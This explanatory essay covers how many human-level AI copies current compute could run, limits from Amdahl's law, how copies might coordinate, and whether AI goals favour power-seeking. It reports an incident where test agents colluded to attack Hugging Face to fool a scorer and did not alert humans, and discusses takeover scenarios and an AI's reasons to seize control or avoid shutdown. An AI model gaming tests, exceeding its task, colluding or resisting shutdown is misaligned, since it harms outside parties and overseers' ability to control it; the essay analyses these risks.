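The computers of one leading AI company could probably do as much work as several million people, if we count only the tasks that today's AI systems can do. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people. If the same computers could run an AI with the abilities of a genius, its developer would have plenty of copies. The copies might also think much faster than people, but most projects would speed up by less than that, because thinking is only part of the work.

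### Why copies are cheap

It takes about thirty years to produce a surgeon, and a hospital that wants a second one has to hire someone else who has spent as long learning. Training an AI model is also slow and expensive, but a developer only has to do it once. The result is a file of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and every copy has all the skills of the original.

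Running the copies costs money because each one needs computer chips and electricity for as long as it works. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who might pay an engineer $50 to $100 for an hour spent debugging code. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, could do a task of that length for $1 to $10. The number of copies that can run depends on how many chips there are and how much computation each copy needs.

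### Karnofsky's calculation

In 2022, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. His post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it, just as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than anybody spends on using it. Once a company has trained a human-level system, it can use the same computers to run copies:

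years of work by one copy = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would use 10^14 operations per second. The same amount of computation as training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years, or run 320 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He added that the copies could earn money to rent more computers, which might soon bring their numbers into the billions.

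Karnofsky's arithmetic is right, but his inputs are guesses. He adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computing needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the human brain. According to his notes, he assumed that running the system would take a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training it would take ten times as much as the report projected anyone could afford in 2036, the year he imagined such a system arriving. Using the report's figures for both would reduce the answer from 320 million copies to 3.2 million. Karnofsky defends his choice by noting that using all of the report's central estimates would have given a larger number than his, since they imply a later and bigger training run.

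The size of the training run largely determines the number of copies. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so Karnofsky's figure is nearly 50,000 times larger. If developers reach human-level AI with a run of 10^28 operations, the training computers could run only 3.2 million copies for a year, even if each copy needs as little computing power as he assumes. If human-level AI arrives sooner, there will probably be fewer copies of it at first.

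### What present hardware could run

More recent estimates start from the chips that companies already have. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computers could generate about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to complete eight hours' worth of human software tasks, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and settled on 7 million.

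*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to estimate how many top researchers AI running on OpenAI's computers could replace, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models. Two rougher estimates cover all the world's AI chips. Milkweed's *Compute as People* counts those in place at the end of 2024, and *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) counts those in place in early 2026.

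| Estimate | Hardware | Equivalent workers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2025 | 7 million | 400,000 to 300 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI, 2026 | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| Milkweed | Worldwide, end of 2024 | 8 million | |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | Worldwide, early 2026 | 6.8 million | |

Oddly, the figures for the whole world are no higher than those for OpenAI alone, in large part because nobody knows how many tokens make up a day's work. Chan and colleagues assume 500,000, while *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* allows for about 2.9 million, which alone makes a nearly sixfold difference. Comparing chips with brains gives even lower numbers. Epoch AI calculates that if a human mind needs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's computers could have run only about 100,000 such minds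 in 2025.

The 50 million geniuses that Amodei imagines fall within the ranges estimated by both Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues. But Epoch AI says OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people today, because most jobs include tasks that AI can't do. These are estimates of how many human-level AI workers the chips could run if developers built one that needed a similar amount of compute.

### How fast could the number grow?

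The number of copies can grow because companies buy more chips and each copy becomes cheaper to run. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that each year, computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold. Together, these would multiply the AI population by 25 every year. As an illustration, they start with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. At 25-fold annual growth, the AI researchers would outnumber the world's ten million human researchers in less than a year and a half, and all 8 billion people in about three and a half years.

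The tenfold fall in costs is the weaker of the two figures. It rests mainly on a comparison between a model that cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and a much smaller one that later cost $0.04 and scored higher on a test of general knowledge. The smaller model may still be worse at other things. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite research on language models implying that halving the cost of running a model takes a fourfold improvement in training. If so, the tenfold yearly improvement they see in training would cut running costs only about threefold. The AI population would then grow about eightfold a year and take more than five years to go from 100,000 to 8 billion. That growth rate is still far higher than that of human researchers, whose number grows by about 4% a year.

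AIs that do research could also speed up this growth by making AI more efficient. The same chips could then run more of these AIs, which could find further improvements. Progress would accelerate if this workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find. Using estimates from past AI research, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, the second would take about three and a half, and nine doublings would take about 17 months. If all the gains went into reducing the computation each copy needs, the same chips could then run 512 times as many copies.

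This calculation leaves out shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, and it assumes that AI has fully taken over AI research. The estimates behind it are also very uncertain. For two of the three areas of AI research they cover, the data don't rule out each doubling taking longer than the last.

### Why there might be fewer copies

The first human-level systems could be much more expensive to run than today's models. Many recent systems get better answers by reasoning at length, which uses a lot of tokens. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model cost roughly $3,000 per task on its highest setting. If a day's research took 50 million tokens instead of 500,000, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000. That is still about twenty times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI companies in 2025. High costs also might not last long. Chan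 and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At the slowest of these rates, a $3,000 task would cost about $37 two years later.

Copies would also compete for chips with other uses, such as serving paying customers and training the next model, so their number would depend heavily on the share of computing power they received. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI at all. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) finds that if only 0.01% to 0.1% of computing power goes to running digital minds, tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of them could run at once by 2030. A company that expected copies doing AI research to put it ahead of its rivals would have a strong reason to set aside a much larger share.

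A third difficulty is finding useful work for so many copies. If a company took on a million new employees, someone would have to divide up the tasks, check the results and decide what to do when teams disagreed. There are already signs of this difficulty. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, reports from OpenAI's data that spending 40 times as much on computing produced only three times as many hours of work. People also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. Copies might manage one another, though that depends on how well they work together. When a computer can check the answer, thousands of copies can already work on one problem, as 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

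### What speed adds

Ten copies can do as much work in a year as one copy running ten times faster, but only the faster copy can do all that work in sequence, using the result of each step in the next. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an influential 2024 forecast from Situational Awareness, predicted that automated AI researchers would soon run at ten or more times human speed.

In one sense, AI has already reached that speed. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that an AI worker produces 100 tokens a second, about 12 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure for human thought. But a model may need many more tokens than a person for the same task. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, it would need between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours for such a task, so it could be more than three times faster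 than the person or nearly three times slower.

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for other things. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can only save the time that part takes. The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, applies to any project:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that goes to the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are building things and waiting for test results. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The whole project then takes 20.8 days, so it goes only about 4.8 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take 20 days.

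| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Speed therefore matters most for work that is nearly all thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. In a conflict, speed would likewise help more with breaking into computer networks than with building an army.

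A similar limit applies to adding copies, because they can divide up only work that can be done at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a rough estimate that employing 100 times as many researchers for a year would achieve about as much as making the existing ones 30 times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays as slow as before. An AI that could do much more thinking could also shorten the slow part by choosing its experiments more carefully, replacing some of them with simulations and getting more out of old data. If this halved the 20 days of building and waiting in the example, the project would go more than nine times as fast, rather than 4.8 times. An AI could not shorten everything in this way, but today's division between thinking and waiting may not be permanent.

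### The evidence from software

Software is a good place to test these ideas because programmers need no materials or laboratories and AI is very good at writing code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes skilled people. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months, and since 2024 they have doubled about every three months. In 2023, the best systems could complete AI research tasks only if they take an expert seconds, but the best systems can now complete some that take hours or days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that AI systems' research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

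An AI with a time horizon of eight hours fails half the time on tasks that take a person that long, so it can't necessarily replace a person for a working day. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and nobody caught the mistakes, the chance of completing all ten would be about one in a thousand. Ten copies could each attempt the same task, but this helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

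*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI also remains weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's.

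METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer AI models as speeding up software developers, which the models of early 2025 had not done. But Chan and colleagues warn that models' success on tests doesn't always make people more productive at real work.

One reason may be that writing code is only part of making software, which also requires deciding what to build and checking that it works. If coding takes a third of the time needed to release an app, then by Amdahl's law, making coding three times faster would make releases only about 1.3 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would make them only 1.5 times faster.

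AI research seems to have sped up. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. METR examined the effects inside the company in October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

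A doubling is modest for a company where AI writes four-fifths of the code, so other parts of research must still be holding progress back. But METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and AI is taking over more of those other parts. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for research and development work that AI does on its own, with people supervising only in broad terms. This work rose from 1% of the company's total in March 2026 to 26% by August. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that are not sped up limit the overall gain, so the limit rises as AI takes over more of them.

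### Would AI supply the numbers that a lone genius lacks?

Grace argued from the Manhattan Project that a machine somewhat smarter than a person falls short of a large project by a factor of about a hundred thousand. For work that people can do at a computer, running many copies of an AI would probably make up that difference. Seven million human-level copies would be more than sufficient, and even 200,000 would be enough. A developer could do this with an AI of about human ability, without superintelligence, if it cost roughly as much to run as today's models.

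Epoch AI's 7 million workers would be a small addition to the world's labour force, too small to bring about explosive economic growth, and the critics could reply that a few million more minds would change little in a world that already has billions. But existing people work for many employers and have many different aims. Seven million copies at one company would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and the company could put them all to work on the same problem.

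Copies of an AI can't do physical work on their own. Much of the Manhattan Project's labour was physical, such as laying pipes, and copies would have to hire people or control machines to do it. Copies could tell a ruler where 100,000 opponents live and plan their arrests in an afternoon, but police officers would still have to make the arrests.

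## Would copies of an AI work together better than people do?

Copies of an AI would probably agree on an aim and share what they know more easily than people do, but they would also be more likely to make the same mistakes. A million copies are more powerful than one only if someone, or the copies themselves, can divide up the work and combine the results. If they do this well, a group of copies could become dangerous before any one of them was much cleverer than a person.

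### What would help copies cooperate?

A company that wants a thousand more workers has to find them, train them, pay them and make sure they do their jobs. A company that uses copies of an AI avoids most of this. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, describes AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. When a task is too large for one agent, the agent can copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

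Copies can also exchange information quickly. Someone who takes over a colleague's job may need weeks to learn what the colleague knew, but a copy can read another copy's notes in seconds. Developers can pool the copies' experience too. If copies of one model advised every patient in a country, the developer could train the next version on all those consultations, far more than any doctor could conduct in a lifetime.

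Members of a human group often want different things, such as promotion, credit or a chance to go home early. Copies of one model have the same training and so probably similar values, but similar values don't guarantee a common goal. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, each copy tries to beat the other. If every copy's goal is for a certain disease to be cured, it doesn't matter which one finds the cure, but if each copy's goal is to get the highest score for its own work, they are rivals.

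Copies should also be good at predicting one another, because each could work out what it would do in another's place. Officers in a coup, by contrast, have to guess which side their colleagues will join. Some people expect AI systems to build trust by reading each other's code as well, but that would work only if each system could check that the other was actually running the code it had shown.

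### What would get in the way?

Copies start out with the same knowledge, but whatever one of them learns on the job stays with that copy unless it tells the others. If a thousand copies each wrote one page of notes a day, each copy would have to read 999 pages a day to keep up, and the group would read almost a million. Human organisations avoid this by having departments and managers, so most people read very little of what their colleagues write. As a result, some people never receive a fact they need.

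Human groups are bad at pooling what their members know. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, cites a review of 65 studies in which groups talked much more about facts everyone already knew than about facts only one member knew. They often missed answers they could have found by combining their separate facts.

To see whether AI agents have a similar problem, Han varied the agents' ability and the group's organisation separately. One puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, and no agent saw enough cards to solve it alone. Some groups used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with rules for dividing up the cards, checking each agent's report against its cards, and collecting the valid reports in one table. Han compared these groups with Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, working without the rules. The organised small models beat the large one by 58 percentage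 points.

The result depended on whether the group's table covered enough of the clues:

| How the rules shared out the cards | Share of decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents with 2 cards each | 36% | 26% |
| 3 agents with 4 cards each | 76% | 96% |
| 4 agents with 4 cards each, no card repeated | 100% | 100% |

A more intelligent model can make better use of the clues it has, but it can't deduce anything from clues it never receives. In other tasks, where the model had all the raw information and only needed to organise it, the most capable models needed less help from the rules. The rules didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they helped Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat and DeepSeek V3.2 a lot.

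Human groups also need ways to stop members from lying for their own benefit. In a simulation where some agents could gain from false reports, Han found that inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%. Penalties made no difference if inspectors couldn't tell which reports were false. Han then put language models in a similar position, and they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Copies might therefore need less policing than people, though these models may not have identified an advantage in lying.

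Han's experiments show that adding copies, or making them cleverer, doesn't automatically produce a capable group. The tasks were artificial and Han wrote the rules, so the experiments don't show whether agents would organise themselves well. But once a developer has found rules that work, it can give them to every group of copies at once, whereas a badly run company can't copy a good company's management that way.

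### The cost of shared mistakes

If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses is usually better than most of the individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. Copies of one model are more likely to be wrong in the same direction, and then averaging doesn't help much. A standard formula shows how many independent judges a group is worth:

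effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n correlated judges has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of k independent judges has an error variance of σ²/k. Setting these variances equal and solving for k gives the formula.

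| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Together, a thousand copies whose errors correlate at 0.5 are about as accurate as two independent judges, and a million copies would be hardly any more accurate.

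*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The formula applies to judgements about the same question, not to separate tasks. A thousand copies can translate a thousand books, although if they all misunderstand the same idiom, the mistake will appear in every book that uses it. Shared errors also make it less useful to have many copies look for one answer. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, at least one will succeed 63% of the time, but a thousand copies with the same individual chance that always succeed or fail together will find it only 0.1% of the time.

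Groups can catch shared errors when they have something to check their answers against. In another of Han's experiments, several reports repeated the same misleading clue, and voting and debate didn't remove the error because the agents kept reviewing the same bad evidence. Small models that checked each report against the original records beat the larger model by 68 percentage points. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had a similar advantage because a computer could check their proof, regardless of how many agents believed it.

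Developers could also make errors less alike by using different models or giving the copies different information, but this would reduce the similarity that makes copies easy to coordinate.

### Is a society of agents more intelligent?

Evans and colleagues think the next great advance in intelligence will come from large societies of people and AI agents rather than from a single enormous mind. They compare this advance with language, writing and bureaucracy, which let groups do things that none of their members could do or even understand. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy.

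Their evidence from AI comes mostly from inside single models. They report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems through something like a debate, in which the model questions and corrects itself from different points of view. When researchers encouraged this, the models became more accurate. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but they did it more when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

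In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the essay, Holme points out that groups can also be collectively stupid. Holme thinks the diminishing returns from academic science show that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with group size. Collective intelligence and stupidity might now roughly cancel out, in which case neither people nor AI agents would get much further, but Holme says nobody knows whether they do. Holme also warns against drawing conclusions about AI from human society, because future agents may not resemble people.

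The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against the idea that AI agents have already reached a limit, at least where a computer can check the answers. Holme's warning about analogies is stronger. A debate inside one model suggests that considering several points of view helps, but it is little evidence of how a trillion agents would behave together.

Evans and colleagues also want AI systems with different values to keep each other in check, as courts and governments do. This could work if the systems really are different. An auditor that is a copy of the system it audits may have the same blind spots and the same reasons to excuse what it finds.

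### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, so the incident is unusually good evidence about how copies behave together.

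The agents mostly wanted to pass the test. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, which nobody had intended. They soon found a way to work out the right answers without doing the tasks, but they thought an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained like this. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, and an agent could have more than one:

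| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nobody had told the agents to form a group, but they soon built what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls "a sprawling hierarchy". The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newer agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack quickly joined in.

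Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, in which members of a group leave the work to others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment that would help the rest, often after others had pressured them. But the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment acted in its own interest when its turn came, dropping an ambitious version that might have made it fail its task.

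The agents also coordinated badly at times. One announced a plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another accidentally posted a message in someone else's name. The message board became so crowded that some agents set up separate mailboxes.

The agents' biggest mistake was a shared belief that OpenAI was checking how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI wasn't checking, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. They had got the belief from the research paper about the test, and newcomers could also pick it up from the message board. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Adding more agents increased the labour available without adding the independent judgement that might have ended the project.

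None of the agents in the transcripts tried to alert a human, and a search found only three to six that considered it. If 700 people had taken part, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would be less than one in a thousand. Some agents saw no obvious way to contact anyone, which partly explains why none tried. But many knew that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

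Restraint could also spread through the group. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for permission. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

The incident shows that large numbers of agents can start cooperating without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence that they cooperated because they were copies. They were all trying to pass the same test, and people given the same impossible exam might also help each other cheat. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so cooperation can extend beyond copies of one model, although both models came from OpenAI.

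It is also hard to say how effective the cooperation was. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no agent would have reached alone, but in the period they studied it never found a general way to fool the scorer. They had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, and they worry that this made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The AI they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was similar to the agents it was investigating and often accepted their point of view.

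Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though this is a personal impression rather than a measurement. Cotra imagines agents hiding inside an AI company, drawing in newer models and slowly gaining control of the company's work. The agents in the incident were trying to pass a test, and their attack faded after many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment for reasons the investigators don't know. A group trying to take over would have to keep its computers running while people tried to switch them off. However, these agents made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra fears that a group that tried to hide might not give such a clear warning.

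### Why haven't corporations taken over?

Grace rewrites the case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from what most people want. It is hard to give them exactly the right goals, and large ones can already do things that no individual could. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to take control of the future and ruin it. They do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

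She anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they are made of people, or aren't intelligent or coherent enough. If one of these differences makes corporations safe, she says, the argument about AI has to include it as a premise and show that it doesn't apply to AI.

Defenders of the argument say that even a huge corporation contains only a tiny part of humanity, that its members only partly share its goals, and that it loses a great deal to poor coordination. They conclude that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined, whereas AI systems could keep growing in number and ability.

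The claim about size is true of corporations, since the largest private employer has about two million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000 worldwide. But size doesn't yet distinguish AI very sharply, because one company could run perhaps several million copies of a human-level AI on today's chips, if such a system existed. The main difference is how fast the numbers can grow. An AI company can add copies as fast as it can obtain chips and make its models cheaper to run, while a corporation has to compete with other employers for workers from a slowly growing population.

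The claim about coordination is only partly true of current AI. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared their discoveries freely and needed no wages, but a competent company would probably have asked someone whether the scorer worked as everyone assumed. Han's results also suggest that groups of capable agents can fail badly without good rules. Current AI groups seem better than companies at getting members to help, but worse at noticing that the whole project rests on a mistake.

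The history of corporations is also not reassuring enough to support Grace's argument. The English East India Company conquered much of India and had an army of around 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century. Most of its soldiers were Indian, so it too depended on recruiting local people. Parliament gradually brought the company under control, and the British government took over its rule in India in 1858. Corporations have stayed within limits partly because states were stronger.

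Employees also limit what a corporation can do, just as soldiers and officials can limit a ruler. An engineer whose company decided to poison a city's water could resign or call the police. A group of AI agents has no members who would do this, and in July 2026 none of the agents called anyone. This difference already exists, and it is a better reason to distinguish AI from corporations than size or coordination.

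For now, corporations have advantages that AI agents lack. They can own property, sign contracts, sue and lobby governments, while the agents depend on computers that belong to somebody else. But a corporation that replaced most of its staff with copies of an AI would keep its property and legal rights while losing many of the people who might have refused to take part.

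## Would an AI's goals make its intelligence more dangerous than a person's?

An AI's goals could make its intelligence more dangerous than a person's. Most people who are capable enough to seize power don't try, because they already have much of what they want, they care about others and they don't want to go to prison. An AI might lack some or all of these reasons, and more intelligence would then make it more dangerous. But an AI with modest goals, or one that cared about people, might never have a reason to seize power, however intelligent it was. Developers can't yet reliably choose an AI's goals or check which goals it has.

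### What LeCun and his critics agree on

LeCun and his critics both think that intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't give it any. They disagree about what follows.

LeCun concludes that machines will not want to dominate people, because machines did not evolve a drive to dominate. He told TIME that orangutans also lack this drive, because they are not social animals and would have no use for it. He thinks it would be stupid to give an AI the goal of dominating, and that nobody would buy such a system.

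His critics point out that evolution also gave people a conscience. Sympathy, shame and a sense of fairness helped our ancestors live in groups, just as ambition helped some of them rise within those groups. If a machine lacks ambition because it didn't evolve, it may lack a conscience for the same reason. Such a machine would not set out to hurt anyone, but it would have no conscience to stop it when hurting someone was useful.

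TIME's interviewer replied that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power, and asked what would happen if one of them programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun answered that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would defeat it, just as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if powerful AI were open to everyone. LeCun's answer works only if the strongest systems are the well-behaved ones, so he is assuming that their developers have succeeded in giving them good goals.

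The most common reply to LeCun is that an agent can seek control without any drive to dominate, because control is useful. A builder who drains a marsh to put up houses destroys the frogs' home without any wish to dominate them. An AI could likewise take control from people because they were using something it needed, or because they might switch it off. It might even work helpfully for years first, as some dictators did before they came to power. This reply assumes that the AI's goals conflict with what people want, while LeCun assumes that they won't, because people will have set them.

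### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

This reply draws on two claims that Bostrom set out in 2012. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent has for its own sake. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence cares only about making paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. LeCun accepts something close to it, since he thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. But if the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't bring kindness either, so we can't assume that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is right and do it.

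Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the means that Bostrom proposed: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025) explains the reason for keeping one's goals unchanged in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* If somebody changed a paperclip-maker's goal to having as few paperclips as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so a machine with the goal of making paperclips would try to prevent the change.

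Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often run together claims that need separate support:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim is hard to deny, but the others don't follow from it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. The case for danger depends on the third claim, and to judge it we need to know what else an AI would care about and how likely it would be to succeed.

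### When does seeking control pay?

Suppose an agent can either go on doing what others permit or try to seize control. If it always chooses the option with the better expected result, it will try to seize control when

p × (value of success) + (1 − p) × (value of failure) > value of complying

Here p is the chance of success. Rearranging this gives the chance that the agent needs before the attempt is worthwhile:

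p > (value of complying − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure)

A government minister who is thinking about a coup might value her present life at 80, prison at 0, and life as a dictator at only 90, because she already has a family, friends and a comfortable home, and power can't add much to these. She would need a chance of success above 80/90, or about 89%, for a coup to be worth attempting. About half of the attempted coups between 1950 and 2000 failed, so she has good reason not to try.

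Suppose an AI's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Using all the world's computers would be worth 100 to it, using the 1% its owner allows is worth 1, and being switched off is worth 0. If it would be switched off for trying and failing to take over all the computers, it would need only a greater than 1% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| Agent | Chance needed | If its chance is 0.1% | If its chance is 50% | If its chance is 95% |
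|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister | 89% | Complies | Complies | Tries to seize control |
| The AI | 1% | Complies | Tries to seize control | Tries to seize control |

An agent's goals determine how likely success must be before it stops complying, and its ability helps determine how likely success is. If the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 50%, the minister still complies, but the AI changes from a useful calculator into a threat. At 0.1% both comply, so we can't infer the AI's goals from its good behaviour at that stage.

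At a 95% chance of success, even the minister tries to seize power, because a comfortable life and the fear of prison don't restrain someone who is almost certain to win. A conscience could restrain her whatever the odds. If she would be so ashamed of ruling by force that she values it at only 40, she would prefer her present life even to a successful takeover.

These numbers are invented, and real cases are more complicated. Greater ability might also make complying more attractive, because a very capable AI could get much of what it wanted through honest work and trade. But an AI that expected its developer to retrain or replace it within months would lose little if an attempt failed.

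### Which human restraints would an AI have?

Several things restrain human ambition, and each of them affects a different part of the calculation.

| Restraint | How it works in people | Would a trained AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable wants | Power adds little to an already good life | Only if it can fully achieve its goals. It can finish a report, but it can always make more profit |
| Mortality | People have limited time to use power, and their rule ends when they die | Not in the same way. People can stop a copy, but the model lasts as long as someone keeps the file |
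| Sympathy | Success feels bad if it hurts others | Possibly. It learns from human writing what kindness is, but it may not care |
| Fear of punishment | Failure means prison or death | Partly. Developers can shut it down or retrain it, but this deters it only if it minds and expects them to notice |
| Dependence on others | Rulers need other people's work, obedience and company | For now, because people run the power stations and make the chips. It has no obvious need for company |

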